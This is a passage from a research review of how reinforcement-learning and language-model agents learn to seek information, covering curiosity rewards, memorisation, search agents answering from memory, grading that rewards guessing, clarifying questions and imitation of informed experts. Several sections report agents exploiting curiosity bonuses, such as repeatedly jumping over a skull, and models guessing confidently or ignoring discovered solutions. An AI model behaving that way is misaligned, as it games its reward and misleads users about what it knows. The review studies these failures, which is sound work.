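*Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) applies the same idea to a game played over several matches. The agent gets a reward for reducing the entropy of its beliefs about the game's hidden parameters and about relics on the map. The weight of this reward shrinks from match to match, so the agent investigates in early matches and, in later ones, uses what it has learned.

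Within-episode novelty can work badly when the map never changes. In another of Henaff and colleagues' tests, a fixed map contained several corridors, most of them dead ends. Agents scored 0.96 with the lifetime bonus and 0.10 with the within-episode bonus. The within-episode bonus is as high for returning to a dead end explored in an earlier episode as for trying a new corridor. Lifetime novelty also did well on changing maps when it counted the game's text messages instead of positions. A message such as "You see here a key" means the same on every map, so a reward for rare messages leads the agent to useful events wherever they happen. Multiplying the two bonuses gave more reliable results across both kinds of task.

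A new observation also may not be informative, and a familiar one may matter a great deal. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that two common within-episode bonuses measure novelty from raw observations, whereas in a partly hidden world the relevant quantity depends on the whole history. An empty cupboard looks the same at any point in a search, but it shows that the object isn't in the house only if the agent has already looked everywhere else.

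### Does curiosity collect the wrong facts?

A reward for information of any kind would lead the doctor to order the strain test, which is useless for the diagnosis. Burda and colleagues observed something similar in Montezuma's Revenge. Once their agent had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, it often started jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Dangerous situations are hard to reach and survive, so they stayed rare in the agent's experience and it kept getting rewarded for them.

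Curiosity also didn't help the agent plan ahead. The last room on the first level lies behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once, so the player has to leave two easier doors closed to reach that room. The agent rarely did so, because opening the easier doors earned points at once and the curiosity reward for saving the keys was too small to make up for those points.

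Defenders of curiosity rewards usually argue that irrelevant exploration is better than none when the agent almost never reaches a reward. Pathak and colleagues' maze results support this. When the agent started in random places, some of them close to the vest it had to reach, it learned even without curiosity, and curiosity only made learning faster. When it started 270 steps away, it succeeded only with curiosity. The exploration skills also carried over to a new map. An agent trained on one Doom map with curiosity alone, then given the task reward on a different map, learned faster and scored higher than a curious agent that started from scratch.

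This defence depends on the reward being rare. An agent that answers yes-or-no questions is right about half the time by guessing, so it already has plenty of rewards to learn from, and adding a curiosity reward needs another justification. Games may also make the method look more useful than it is elsewhere. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* suggests that in environments designed by people, the task reward often coincides with finding new things. Nobody designs a hospital's tests to reward novelty, and most of the unfamiliar ones would be useless for a given patient.

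Even where curiosity helps, it is hard to choose how heavily to weight the curiosity reward. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022) found that a large curiosity reward disrupted training and a small one had little effect. The results also depended on how quickly the reward faded. Developers usually try many settings and report the best, but this search can itself steer the agent towards the solution, so it may account for some of the improvement credited to curiosity.

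Schäfer and colleagues propose training two policies. One explores using both the curiosity reward and the task's reward, and the other learns from the resulting data using only the task's reward. The second policy can benefit from the exploration without being rewarded for curious behavior such as jumping over skulls. In some tasks it reached its final performance with up to about 40% fewer interactions than ordinary curious agents, though in several others training remained unstable.

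### People and curious agents in the same game

If curiosity rewards captured what makes people good at exploring, agents trained on them should behave somewhat like people. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, tested this with Crafter, a simplified game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, build tools and fend off monsters. They let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play for up to 20 minutes. The players learned the controls but saw no score and received no goal.

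The researchers trained one agent to visit diverse states and another to cross from familiar into unfamiliar territory. A third received a reward designed for the game's achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. They trained each agent for a million steps and repeated the training 13 times from different starting points.

Adults did better than both curious agents on every measure of exploration, including the number of achievements and the share of the map they visited. The agent with the tailored reward also beat the curious agents on most measures, and it matched the adults on achievements per episode. But agents needed over 100 times as many interactions as people to reach similar performance. Part of this gap must come from experience, because over half of the adults and about three quarters of the children had played Minecraft before, while the agents had no prior experience.

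Lidayan and colleagues then measured how far each player's behaviour satisfied three common objectives. *Entropy* is high when a player visits many different states about equally often. *Empowerment* is high when the player's actions have varied and predictable effects:

empowerment(s) = max I(s′; a | s)

Empowerment is the largest amount of information that a choice of action a in state s can carry about the next state s′. The other two objectives were entropy and information gain. People with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements, but people with higher information gain did not do so consistently. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. The researchers suggest that an agent might do best by seeking variety early and control later.

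This doesn't show that information gain is a poor guide to exploration in general. The study estimated it from how often a player had tried each action in each state, so a new action scored well even if nothing happened. Most actions in Crafter have no effect in most situations, so a player could score highly by pressing every button everywhere. The estimate is closer to a measure of novelty than to Lindley's measure of information. A correlation also can't show which objective the players were pursuing, since a skilled player will end up visiting more states and controlling more of them whatever their motive.

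Ten of the children talked to themselves enough for the recordings to be analysed. Those who more often stated goals, such as "I need to mine some stuff", also unlocked more achievements, with a correlation of 0.8. The share of remarks that were questions wasn't linked to achievements. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and ten children are too few for a firm conclusion, but it fits the view that people explore with a purpose that a general reward for novelty doesn't supply.

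### Curiosity rewards for language models

Since 2025, researchers have added curiosity rewards to the training of language models, mostly for reasoning problems. *CDE* (2025) gives a bonus for answers to which the model assigned a low probability. It caps the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward, because the model could otherwise earn it with strange but poor answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly rewards reasoning steps that had a low probability under the model. *Count Counts* (2025) estimates how often the model has followed similar lines of reasoning and rewards the rarer ones. It reports significantly better results on difficult reasoning tests.

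Amayuelas and colleagues object to calling this curiosity. These rewards measure variety in the model's own output, and the model can vary its answers endlessly without learning anything about the world. They argue that a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond and improve those predictions during the episode. They say it must also choose actions it expects to improve them further, and keep what it learned after the text leaves its context. An agent with open-ended curiosity must also choose what to investigate.

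The objection is partly about terminology, and rewarding variety can be useful when a problem already contains all the facts. But for information seeking, the distinction between varying answers and gathering facts is essential. A model that writes ten different guesses about a patient's illness learns nothing new about the patient, as it could by ordering a test. To answer a single question, an agent most needs to choose actions for what they will reveal. Lasting memory matters less, since the agent can usually keep one episode in its context.

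Amayuelas and colleagues describe three systems that come closer. *WorldLLM* keeps a list of plain-language hypotheses about its environment, revises them after each result and uses prediction errors to decide what to try next. A version that used learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. *SENSEI* trains a model of its world from its own experience and seeks out situations where that model's predictions are uncertain. *AutoDiscovery* has a language model rate how likely a hypothesis is before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards experiments that change the rating. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) uses uncertainty as a trigger instead of a reward. When its agent is uncertain about how an unfamiliar phone app works, it looks up information and writes a summary for later use.

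The clearest evidence that a simple curiosity reward can improve a language model's information gathering comes from *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model on household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld, such as finding a knife, cleaning it and putting it away. Models trained on such tasks often get stuck, repeating an impossible action or going back and forth between the fridge and the microwave. The researchers implemented within-episode novelty as a penalty, subtracting one fortieth of the reward for success whenever an observation repeated one from earlier in the episode. They decided against a bonus for new observations because it might lead the agent to explore things unrelated to the task.

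To isolate the penalty's effect, the experiment compared two otherwise identical agents in unfamiliar homes, one trained for 100 steps with the penalty and the other for 100 steps without it.

| In unfamiliar homes | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Observations that repeated an earlier one | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Information-gathering actions that revealed something new | 40.4% | 67.1% |
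| Episodes in which the agent found the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |

After longer training, the agent with the penalty completed 94.5% of tasks in unfamiliar homes, compared with 82.8% for a strong competing method. When it failed, it usually kept finding new things until it ran out of steps, so the penalty had stopped the repetition but did not always lead the agent to what it needed.

The penalty suits ALFWorld because a repeated observation there nearly always means a wasted step. It would suit the doctor less well, because a second test that agrees with the first produces the same text. The penalty would apply even though the second result raises the belief in that illness from 0.8 to 0.94. Dupty and colleagues also expect larger models to get stuck less often, which would leave less for the penalty to correct.

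An agent also has to use the new information it encounters. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) placed task solutions where language-model agents were likely to find them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in about 80% of runs but used it in only 37 to 50%. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, agents found documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of attempts, but used the command in fewer than 7%. A reward for new observations would have counted nearly all of those attempts as successful exploration.

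## Why do agents trained on fixed answers memorise instead of investigating?

Unlike a curiosity reward, an outcome reward encourages a query only if the reply makes a correct answer more likely. Suppose an agent answers correctly with probability e when it has seen the evidence and with probability m when it relies on memory. Looking then raises its expected reward by

e − m

before the agent pays for any queries. If a question always has the same answer, m rises to 1 once the agent has met it a few times, and looking has nothing left to add.

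The policy gradient given earlier changes the probability of a query in proportion to R − V(h), the actual reward minus the expected one. Once the agent has memorised the answer, R is 1 whether it walks to the kitchen, stays in the backyard or stops at once. V(h) is also 1, so the difference is zero and training no longer favours useful queries over useless ones. If each query carries even a small penalty, stopping at once earns the most reward, and training removes any searching the agent had begun to do.

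Networks also tend to learn to memorise sooner than they learn to investigate, because memorising only requires linking a question to a word, and the network can learn from the correct answer after every episode. To investigate, the network has to find a series of useful commands, at first by chance, and then interpret the result.

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue more generally, in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, that an agent has nothing more to learn from a fixed challenge it can already solve and is unlikely to learn much from one far beyond its ability. The text games about the ghargh had both problems.

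### Perfect answers without evidence

Yuan and colleagues used a generator that built houses and scattered objects through them at random. In one version every house had the same six rooms, and in the other the layout varied, with 2 to 12 rooms. The agent composed each command from an action, a modifier and an object, as in "open wooden door". An average game allowed over 8,000 such combinations, but the game recognised only a small part of them.

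The questions asked where an object was (location), whether the house contained it (existence), or whether it had some property, such as being edible or sharp (attribute). Only attribute questions used made-up names, and they were also the hardest to investigate. To find out whether an object was sharp, for example, the agent had to pick it up, find food that could be cut, and try to cut it.

The researchers trained agents on 1, 2, 10, 100 or 500 games, each with several questions, or on an unlimited set, with a new game for every episode. The generator could produce more than 10⁴⁰ different games from the six-room map alone. They tested the agents on 500 games that none had seen, with one question each.

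Each agent had one part that chose commands and another that answered. The answering part learned from the correct answers by supervised learning. For the part that chose commands, Yuan and colleagues designed two rewards. One was a within-episode novelty bonus of 1 point for each new text the agent saw. The other was a *sufficient information bonus* of up to 1 point for stopping with enough evidence:

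- For a location question, the object had to appear in the last observation.
- For an existence question, the same rule applied if the object existed. If it didn't, the bonus depended on how much of the house the agent had explored.
- For an attribute question, the agent had to carry out a suitable test, such as trying to cut something. It could also earn 0.1 for seeing the object and up to 0.1 for exploring.

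The second bonus doubles as a measure of how much evidence the agent had gathered. These are the results on attribute questions for the simplest of the three learning methods, on the six-room map:

| Games in training | Training accuracy | Evidence in training | Accuracy on new games | Evidence on new games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.049 | 50% | 0.035 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.055 | 52% | 0.030 |
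| 100 | 84% | 0.019 | 50% | 0.014 |
| 500 | 70% | 0.015 | 53% | 0.014 |
| Unlimited | 56% | 0.034 | 51% | 0.016 |

The agent scored perfectly in training while gathering almost no evidence, but on new games it did about as well as a coin toss. Anyone who looked only at training accuracy would have concluded that it had mastered the task.

The made-up names, meant to stop agents from answering without looking, may even have made memorising easier. When the same few games repeat, each invented word always goes with the same answers, so it works as a label for them.

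Location questions produced a different kind of memorising. The answering part had to pick a word from the text in front of it, so the agent couldn't answer without going to the right place. After training on a single game, it found the object and answered correctly in 97% of training episodes. On new games, it found the object only 16% of the time and answered 12% of the questions correctly. It had apparently memorised routes to particular objects, which didn't help in houses where those objects were in different places.

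Agents that had memorised the answers could respond without evidence, but the sufficient information bonus still rewarded them for gathering it, so memorising can't fully explain why they gathered so little. Yuan and colleagues point out that some attributes take a long procedure to verify, and suggest rewarding the steps along the way. An agent that never completes the procedure by chance never receives the main part of the bonus, so it can't learn from that reward.

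### Why new games were not enough

With unlimited games, the agents had nothing to memorise because games hardly ever repeated. They needed evidence to beat chance on attribute questions, but they still gathered almost none. In the table, training accuracy drops from 100% to 56%, and accuracy on new games stays near 50%.

They did somewhat better on the easier questions. On new games in the six-room house, agents trained on the unlimited supply answered 22 to 28% of location questions correctly, compared with 3% for random guessing. On existence questions they scored 63 to 69% across both kinds of map. People answered every question correctly except attribute questions in houses with varying layouts, where they scored 75%. Each human score is an average over only three participants.

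It is hard to explain how one learning method reached 81% in training on attribute questions on the varying maps, despite an unlimited supply of games and an evidence score of only 0.055. Yuan and colleagues suggest that small houses made parts of the task easier to learn. What the agent learned didn't carry over to the test games, where it scored 51%.

Two further experiments separated searching from answering. In the first, the researchers counted only the location questions for which an agent had found the object. Agents trained on at least 10 games answered 85 to 100% of these correctly, and those trained on unlimited games got all of them right. Random guessing under the same condition scored only 15 to 17%, even though having the object in view makes the question easier. So when agents trained on unlimited games answered a location question wrongly, it was nearly always because they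 had not found the object.

In the second, the researchers removed the need to search. They recorded a route through each house that was certain to reveal the answer, joined the observations from each route into a document, and trained a standard reading network on the documents. It scored 86% on location questions, 90% on existence questions and 93% on attribute questions, on which the agents had done no better than chance. This network differed from the agents' and never had to answer from an incomplete search, so the comparison isn't exact, but a gap of about 40 points leaves little doubt that finding the evidence was the main difficulty.

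### Answering questions about a house blindfolded

In the smallest sets of text games, an agent could answer every question from memory. Memory can also weaken the incentive to look when answers vary, if some are much more common than others. In *embodied question answering*, for example, a simulated robot starts somewhere in a furnished house and has to move around until it can see the answer to a question such as "What color is the car?" The car may be a different colour in another house.

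In *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018) tested programs that received the question but never saw the house. One gave the most common answer to that question in the training set. Another averaged the numerical codes of the words in the question and passed the result to a simple classifier.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to all questions | 17% |
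| Most common answer to the same question | 48% |
| Classifier that sees only the question | Just over 50% |
| Best navigating agent, starting 10 steps from the object | 54% |
| Best navigating agent, starting 50 steps away | 44% |
| Classifier that also sees the last five images of an ideal route | 56–57% |

The best navigating agent beat the blindfolded classifier only when it started very close to the object. The main reason is that all but 6 of the 933 test questions had appeared in training. The task excluded the questions with the most predictable answers, but the remaining answers were still unevenly distributed.

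The last row gives a rough value for e − m. Even with ideal navigation, seeing the house added only about five points to the accuracy achieved from the question alone. An agent trained on correct answers would therefore gain about one extra success in twenty episodes by searching perfectly, which is a weak incentive to learn such a difficult skill. Anand and colleagues warn that the ideal routes did not always end with the best view of the object, so the true value of looking was probably higher.

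A similar test from November 2026 used a recent model that had not trained on the questions. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave a small vision-language model 800 multiple-choice questions about simulated houses, on which random guessing scores 33%. Without any images, the model scored 45.4%. When it could explore, it scored 45.5%, although it reached none of its 200 targets and moved about a metre on average. When it was given images from a route that reached the target, it scored 57.4%.

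Part of this failure came from the test, which ended an episode after eight actions in a row without a change of position, even if the model was turning around to look. The totals were also nearly identical partly because a gain on one kind of question happened to offset a loss on another. Exploring helped the model judge whether an object had gone out of view by the end of the route (62% against 36%), but made it worse at judging whether an object had been there at all (41% against 58%). The model was using its observations but had too few of them. Garg and colleagues also found that the model could score 39% from the answer options alone.

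### Reading with most of the text hidden

A large collection of documents makes memorising much harder. *Interactive Machine Comprehension with Information Seeking Agents* (Yuan, Fu and colleagues, 2019) turned two standard reading tests into searches by hiding every sentence except the first. One test uses Wikipedia passages of about 5 sentences, the other uses news articles of about 30, and each has over 80,000 training questions. The agent could move to the next or previous sentence, jump to the next sentence containing a chosen word, or stop and answer. In a harder version, it could only search for words or stop. It remembered the last one, three or five sentences it had seen, and earned a bonus for stopping when the answer was among them.

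The scores below measure how much the agent's words overlap with the correct answer on documents it had not seen, where 1 is a perfect score. Each score is for the best agent in that setting.

| Test | Overall score | Score when the agent had found the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, all commands | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Wikipedia, word search only | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| News, all commands | 0.36 | 0.62 |
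| News, word search only | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The first row hardly tests searching, because an agent that can step through the text and remember five sentences has nearly all of an average Wikipedia passage in memory. News articles are a better test. The agents clearly learned something general about searching them, because they did as well with word search alone as with all the commands. But they would have scored far higher if they had found the right sentence more often.

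The agents learned less when they had more queries to choose from. With five remembered sentences, the agent limited to word search on Wikipedia passages scored 0.55 when it could search only for words in the question, but 0.22 when it could search for any of about 110,000 words. The learning method also mattered. Agents trained by a policy gradient method did about as well in training as those trained by Q-learning, but scored only 0.16 on new passages where the Q-learning agent scored 0.55. Yuan, Fu and colleagues suspect that the policy gradient agents tried too few different commands, whereas Q-learning forced its agents to experiment.

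The reading agents had an easier task than the agents that faced unlimited text games. Their evidence was usually a few commands away, and a single sentence could answer the question, so random commands led to the evidence often enough for training to reward them.

### Search agents that already know the answer

A language model is trained on a large part of the web before it is trained to search, so it has a high m on many questions that seem to need research. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured this on BrowseComp, a set of questions designed to require long web searches. With tools switched off, the models answered 20 to 45% of the questions correctly within four attempts.

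The study then gave the models a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer. Their average score fell to 6%, compared with 26% when they had no search tool. In ordinary searches, more than half of the queries were based on the model's own ideas rather than on anything it had found. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

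*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that the models mainly use search to confirm guesses from memory. This is sometimes reasonable, because checking a likely guess is often the quickest way to an answer, and a model that finds no support for its guess has reason to doubt it, especially when the remaining documents include misleading ones. It becomes a problem when the model can't draw a good guess from memory. On new questions about obscure events from the previous 90 days, no model scored above 2% without tools. With search, the models scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people solved about 30% of the questions in each set.

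Developers can remove some of the training questions that allow this shortcut. In *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) discarded the search questions that their model could answer with its tools disabled, about a quarter of the set. Training on those questions would have rewarded the model for skipping the research.

### Grading that rewards a guess

A model that has not memorised an answer may still score best by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the way most tests award points. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer, "I don't know" and a request for clarification all earn 0. If the model thinks its best guess has probability p of being right, it can expect to earn p points on average by guessing, so guessing is better than admitting ignorance however small p is. Even a random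 date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being a given person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

They propose announcing a confidence threshold t with each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t) ÷ (1 − t)

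which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. The doctor from the earlier example would face these choices:

| Evidence so far | Probability of being right | Expected score, usual grading | Expected score, 9-point penalty | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.5 | 0.5 | −4 | 0 |
| One test | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1 | 0 |
| Two tests that agree | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0 |

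Under the usual grading, the doctor should always name an illness, but under the penalty, the doctor should name one only when two tests agree. Two tests agree 68% of the time, so a doctor who orders both and says "I don't know" when they disagree scores 0.28 on average. A doctor who orders no tests and always says "I don't know" scores 0. The penalty therefore stops the guessing, but it encourages investigation only if the doctor can order tests and has learned how to use them.

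The usual grading discourages a model from asking the user a clarifying question when the exam treats its first reply as its final answer, because the question then earns 0, the same as a blank page. Other queries still help. Ordering a test before the diagnosis raises the doctor's expected score from 0.5 to 0.8, and searching the web before answering likewise raises a model's expected score. Kalai and colleagues also note that when a search turns up nothing conclusive, the grading still favours a guess.

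Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They showed that guessing is the best strategy under such grading, but they did not train a model under different grading to see whether it would guess less. Recent models do behave as the argument predicts. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models gave 471 answers to questions that lacked necessary context, and they first stated an assumption or mentioned the gap in only 27 of them. About half of the answers to such questions were wrong. At other times, the models asked for clarification instead of guessing.

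A model that rarely asks questions may still benefit from asking them. *InteractComp* (2025) gave search agents ambiguous questions and a simulated user who could clarify them. Forcing the models to interact before they answered raised accuracy from 14% to 40%. The best model reached 71.5% when given all the missing context, so the models' questions recovered only part of the context they needed.

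### Judging a reply by what happens next

Many developers also train language models on human preferences. Raters rank several possible replies to a conversation, and training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this discourages clarifying questions. A rater who sees only the next reply can't see what a question would lead to, and may prefer a complete answer even if it rests on an assumption.

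Their remedy is to let the conversation continue before judging the model's reply. A reply's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. Suppose two users ask the same question about football, one meaning soccer and the other American football. An immediate answer about soccer satisfies one of them and scores ½. If the model instead asks which sport they mean, each user replies and the model answers each of them. If both answers are right, the clarifying question scores 1. Ties go to the immediate answer, so the model has no reason to ask needlessly.

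The experiments used simulated users and three small language models. The test contained 1,960 questions that people had typed into Google. Of these, 1,172 were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 accepted answers each. Scores range from 0 to 100 and combine the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the accepted answers it gave.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
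| Answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after copying example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Then learns from judgments of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Then learns from the result after the user's reply | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Judging single replies helped one model a little and made almost no difference to the other two. Judging replies by the later result improved all three by at least 5 points. The single-reply judgments came from a program trained on 3.8 million preferences, mostly about ordinary answers, but here it was used only to choose between questions. The comparison therefore shows that such judgments are poor at picking out useful questions. It doesn't test whether human raters would prefer an answer over a question, though that remains plausible.

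The simulated users may also have made asking look more valuable than it is, because they knew the correct answer and a person with a factual question normally doesn't. The researchers rejected replies that contained the answer, but a reply could still hint at it. Such hints may explain why asking also helped with unambiguous questions, where Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang, Knox and Choi take that rise as a sign that clarifying questions help a model recover correct answers in general.

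A model that always asks would annoy its users, so the researchers also trained versions that could either ask or answer immediately. These asked in 56 to 61% of cases and scored between 24 and 29, still above the models that never asked. But the Llama 2 version was poor at identifying ambiguous questions. Its decisions to ask or answer matched human judgments of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a program that asked just as often but at random. It was better at predicting when its immediate answer would do, with 61.9% of those decisions correct, compared with 55.4% for the random program.

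## Can information seeking be learned by copying someone who does it?

Suppose a room has ten doors, only one of which leads out, and a note on the wall gives its number. An expert who already knows the right door walks straight to it without reading the note. A student is then trained to copy recordings of this expert. Each door is the right one in about a tenth of the recordings, and nothing the student can see distinguishes one case from another. The student matches the recordings best by giving each door a probability of one tenth, so it gets out one time in ten. It would get out every time if it read the note, but no recording shows anyone doing that, and more recordings of the same expert wouldn't help.

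Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the expert's policy and the student's best copy of it the *imitation gap*. They prove that a student flexible enough to represent any policy, and trained perfectly, ends up with the expert's average behaviour:

π_copy(a | o) = E[ π_expert(a | s) | o ]

Here o is everything the student has observed, and s is the full state, including facts only the expert knows. The average is over all states that fit o.

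This average can be much worse than the best the student could do with what it knows. In one of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, can see only a short distance, and doesn't know which end has the goal. It should pick a direction, walk until that end comes into view, and turn back if the goal isn't there. An expert who knows where the goal is walks straight to it, going left in half the runs and right in the other half, so the copy chooses left or right at random at every step until it sees an end. If the goal is ten squares away and the agent can see one square ahead, searching one end and then the other takes 19 steps on average, while the copy takes 91.

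Copying an expert can also work out worse than learning without one. In another example, one door gives 1 point but needs a long code, which the agent can learn only by trial and error. The other doors open freely, but one of them gives 2 points and the rest take 2 away. The expert always knows which door gives 2 points. A student that copies the expert without knowing this picks a free door at random, and with four doors in total it loses 0.67 points on average. In experiments, imitation alone scored −0.59 and reinforcement learning alone scored 0. Standard methods of combining the two also scored below 0. A student that starts by imitating has to unlearn the habit of opening free doors before it can discover the code.

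Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, trains a second copy of the expert to measure how well the student's observations predict the expert's actions. The student imitates the expert where the predictions are good and learns mostly from rewards elsewhere. ADVISOR scored an average of 1 on the door task, the best possible without the expert's knowledge.

The same study trained simulated robots to navigate homes. When the robot had the coordinates of its destination, imitation alone succeeded 77% of the time and reinforcement learning alone 79%. When it had to look for a kind of object, imitation succeeded only 14% of the time and reinforcement learning 32%. The two tasks differ in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if the expert's recordings show how to reach a known location but not how to search.

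### Mistaking a guess for evidence

An agent that copies an informed expert may also become certain of its own guesses. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is, so anyone watching the expert open box 1 can conclude that the prize is in box 1. A *sequence model*, which is trained to predict each item in a recording from the items before it, learns this rule correctly. When the model chooses a box itself, it picks one at random. It then applies the same rule to its own choice and predicts the prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half.

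Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows. The model's belief is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor is the probability that an expert who knew θ would take action a. The formula should include this factor when the expert chose the action and omit it when the model chose the action without knowing θ, because the model's action is then no evidence about θ.

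When a model mistakes its own actions for the expert's, the error can outweigh real evidence. Ortega and colleagues describe a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The probability it assigns to arm 3 being the best should fall from 0.20 to 0.08. If it treats the pull as the expert's choice, the probability rises to 0.33 despite the loss. In one sample run, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although arm 1 was the best. Two of the three sample runs settled on a wrong arm, while all three runs of a corrected model found the right one.

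For information seeking, the worst consequence is false certainty, because an agent that is certain expects to learn nothing from another query. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the texts it learned from, people who named an author usually knew the name, so the model then treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author.

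Ortega and colleagues solve this by letting the student act during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact states what it would have done at each step. Recordings can't replace this live expert, because once the student departs from a recording, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Another recording that begins with the student's action may come from an episode with a different hidden fact.

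Even the corrected student doesn't become a good investigator. Ortega and colleagues show that it behaves like Thompson sampling, which never takes an action solely to gain information. The student would try the ten doors one by one without reading the note, because the expert wouldn't read it no matter which door was right.

### Copying an experimenter

These problems arise because the expert uses a fact that is missing from the recordings. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) recorded an expert who starts out knowing as little as the student and has to experiment first.

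In the simplest task, each episode has five variables, A to E, linked by a new random causal network. The expert sets each variable in turn to a high or low value and observes how the others change. It then receives a target variable and chooses the intervention that will raise it most. The agent learns only by predicting the expert's actions, without acting itself or receiving any reward.

D never affected E in the training recordings, even indirectly, but it was the main influence on E in the test. The agent, acting for itself for the first time, carried out the experiments, used the unfamiliar link and earned close to the highest possible reward. It matched the expert's final choices more often than four simpler rules did, including one that repeated the experiment that had produced the highest value. Memorised facts about which variable affects which would have misled it, so the agent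 had learned how to use experimental results.

The agent needed to run its own experiments to do this. Agents that had no experimental phase, or that could only watch the variables change on their own, did much worse. The agent also needed varied examples. Its training networks had 1,277 different structures. With 428, it handled new structures less well, and with 195 it did poorly.

However, the task provides little evidence about choosing queries. The expert went through the variables in order, so the agent could memorize the sequence, and only its last decision depended on what it had found. In a second version with ten variables, the agent learned to test only the five relevant ones, even in combinations it had never seen, but a cue had marked those five in advance.

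In another task, the agent saw images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, one of these properties secretly determined the reward, and the agent had to pick an object that was unique in that property. It had three trials to experiment. For instance, it could change an object's colour, pick the object that now stood out and see whether it earned a reward. It then had to make a final choice without changing anything. The agent learned the task much better when it was also trained to predict a sentence explaining each result, such as that shape mattered and this object was the only square.

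Explanations can also determine which rule an agent learns when the recordings fit several. In a related test, the rewarded object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the recordings fitted three rules. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture.

Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four example games, in which only two of the three properties were ever the right one. The model could handle games where the third property was right, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

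Ortega and colleagues had warned that, in general, recordings alone aren't enough to learn from. Lampinen and colleagues' findings don't contradict this, because their expert's final choice depended on experimental results that were also available to the student in the recording.

### Copying a Bayesian teacher

In November 2026, Li and colleagues tested whether a language model can learn to choose its questions from an expert whose every question depends on the earlier answers. Their teacher is a small Bayesian program that asks the question with the highest expected information gain. It played three kinds of puzzle:

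- *Circuit Decoding* hides three circuits built from AND, OR and NOT gates. Each has three inputs that can be 0 or 1, which makes 24 outputs in all. The player knows how many gates of each type there are, may look up 18 outputs, and must then state all 24.
- *Movie Recommendation* has a simulated user who cares to different, hidden degrees about eight attributes of films. The player asks ten questions about which of two films the user prefers, then recommends one of 40 others.
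- *Word Guess* hides one of 40 five-letter words. After each guess, colours show which letters are right and which are in the wrong place. The player has 40 attempts.

The teacher played about 3,400 to 3,600 training games of each kind, none of which used a circuit table, set of film preferences or secret word from the test. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to reproduce the teacher's side of the games. Some students copied only the questions and final answers. Others also copied the teacher's belief, writing it out before each action. In the circuit games, the belief was the probability that each output is 1. In the film games, it was an estimate of the user's preferences and, at the end, a score for each film. In the word games, it was a check of every remaining candidate against the latest colours.

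| Player | Circuit puzzles fully solved | Rank of recommended film (0 is best, 0.5 is chance) | Attempts to find the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.00 | 0.50 | 32.0 |
| Student that copies actions | 0.92 | 0.40 | 19.2 |
| Student that copies actions and beliefs | 0.93 | 0.10 | 3.4 |
| Teacher | 1.00 | 0.07 | 2.3 |

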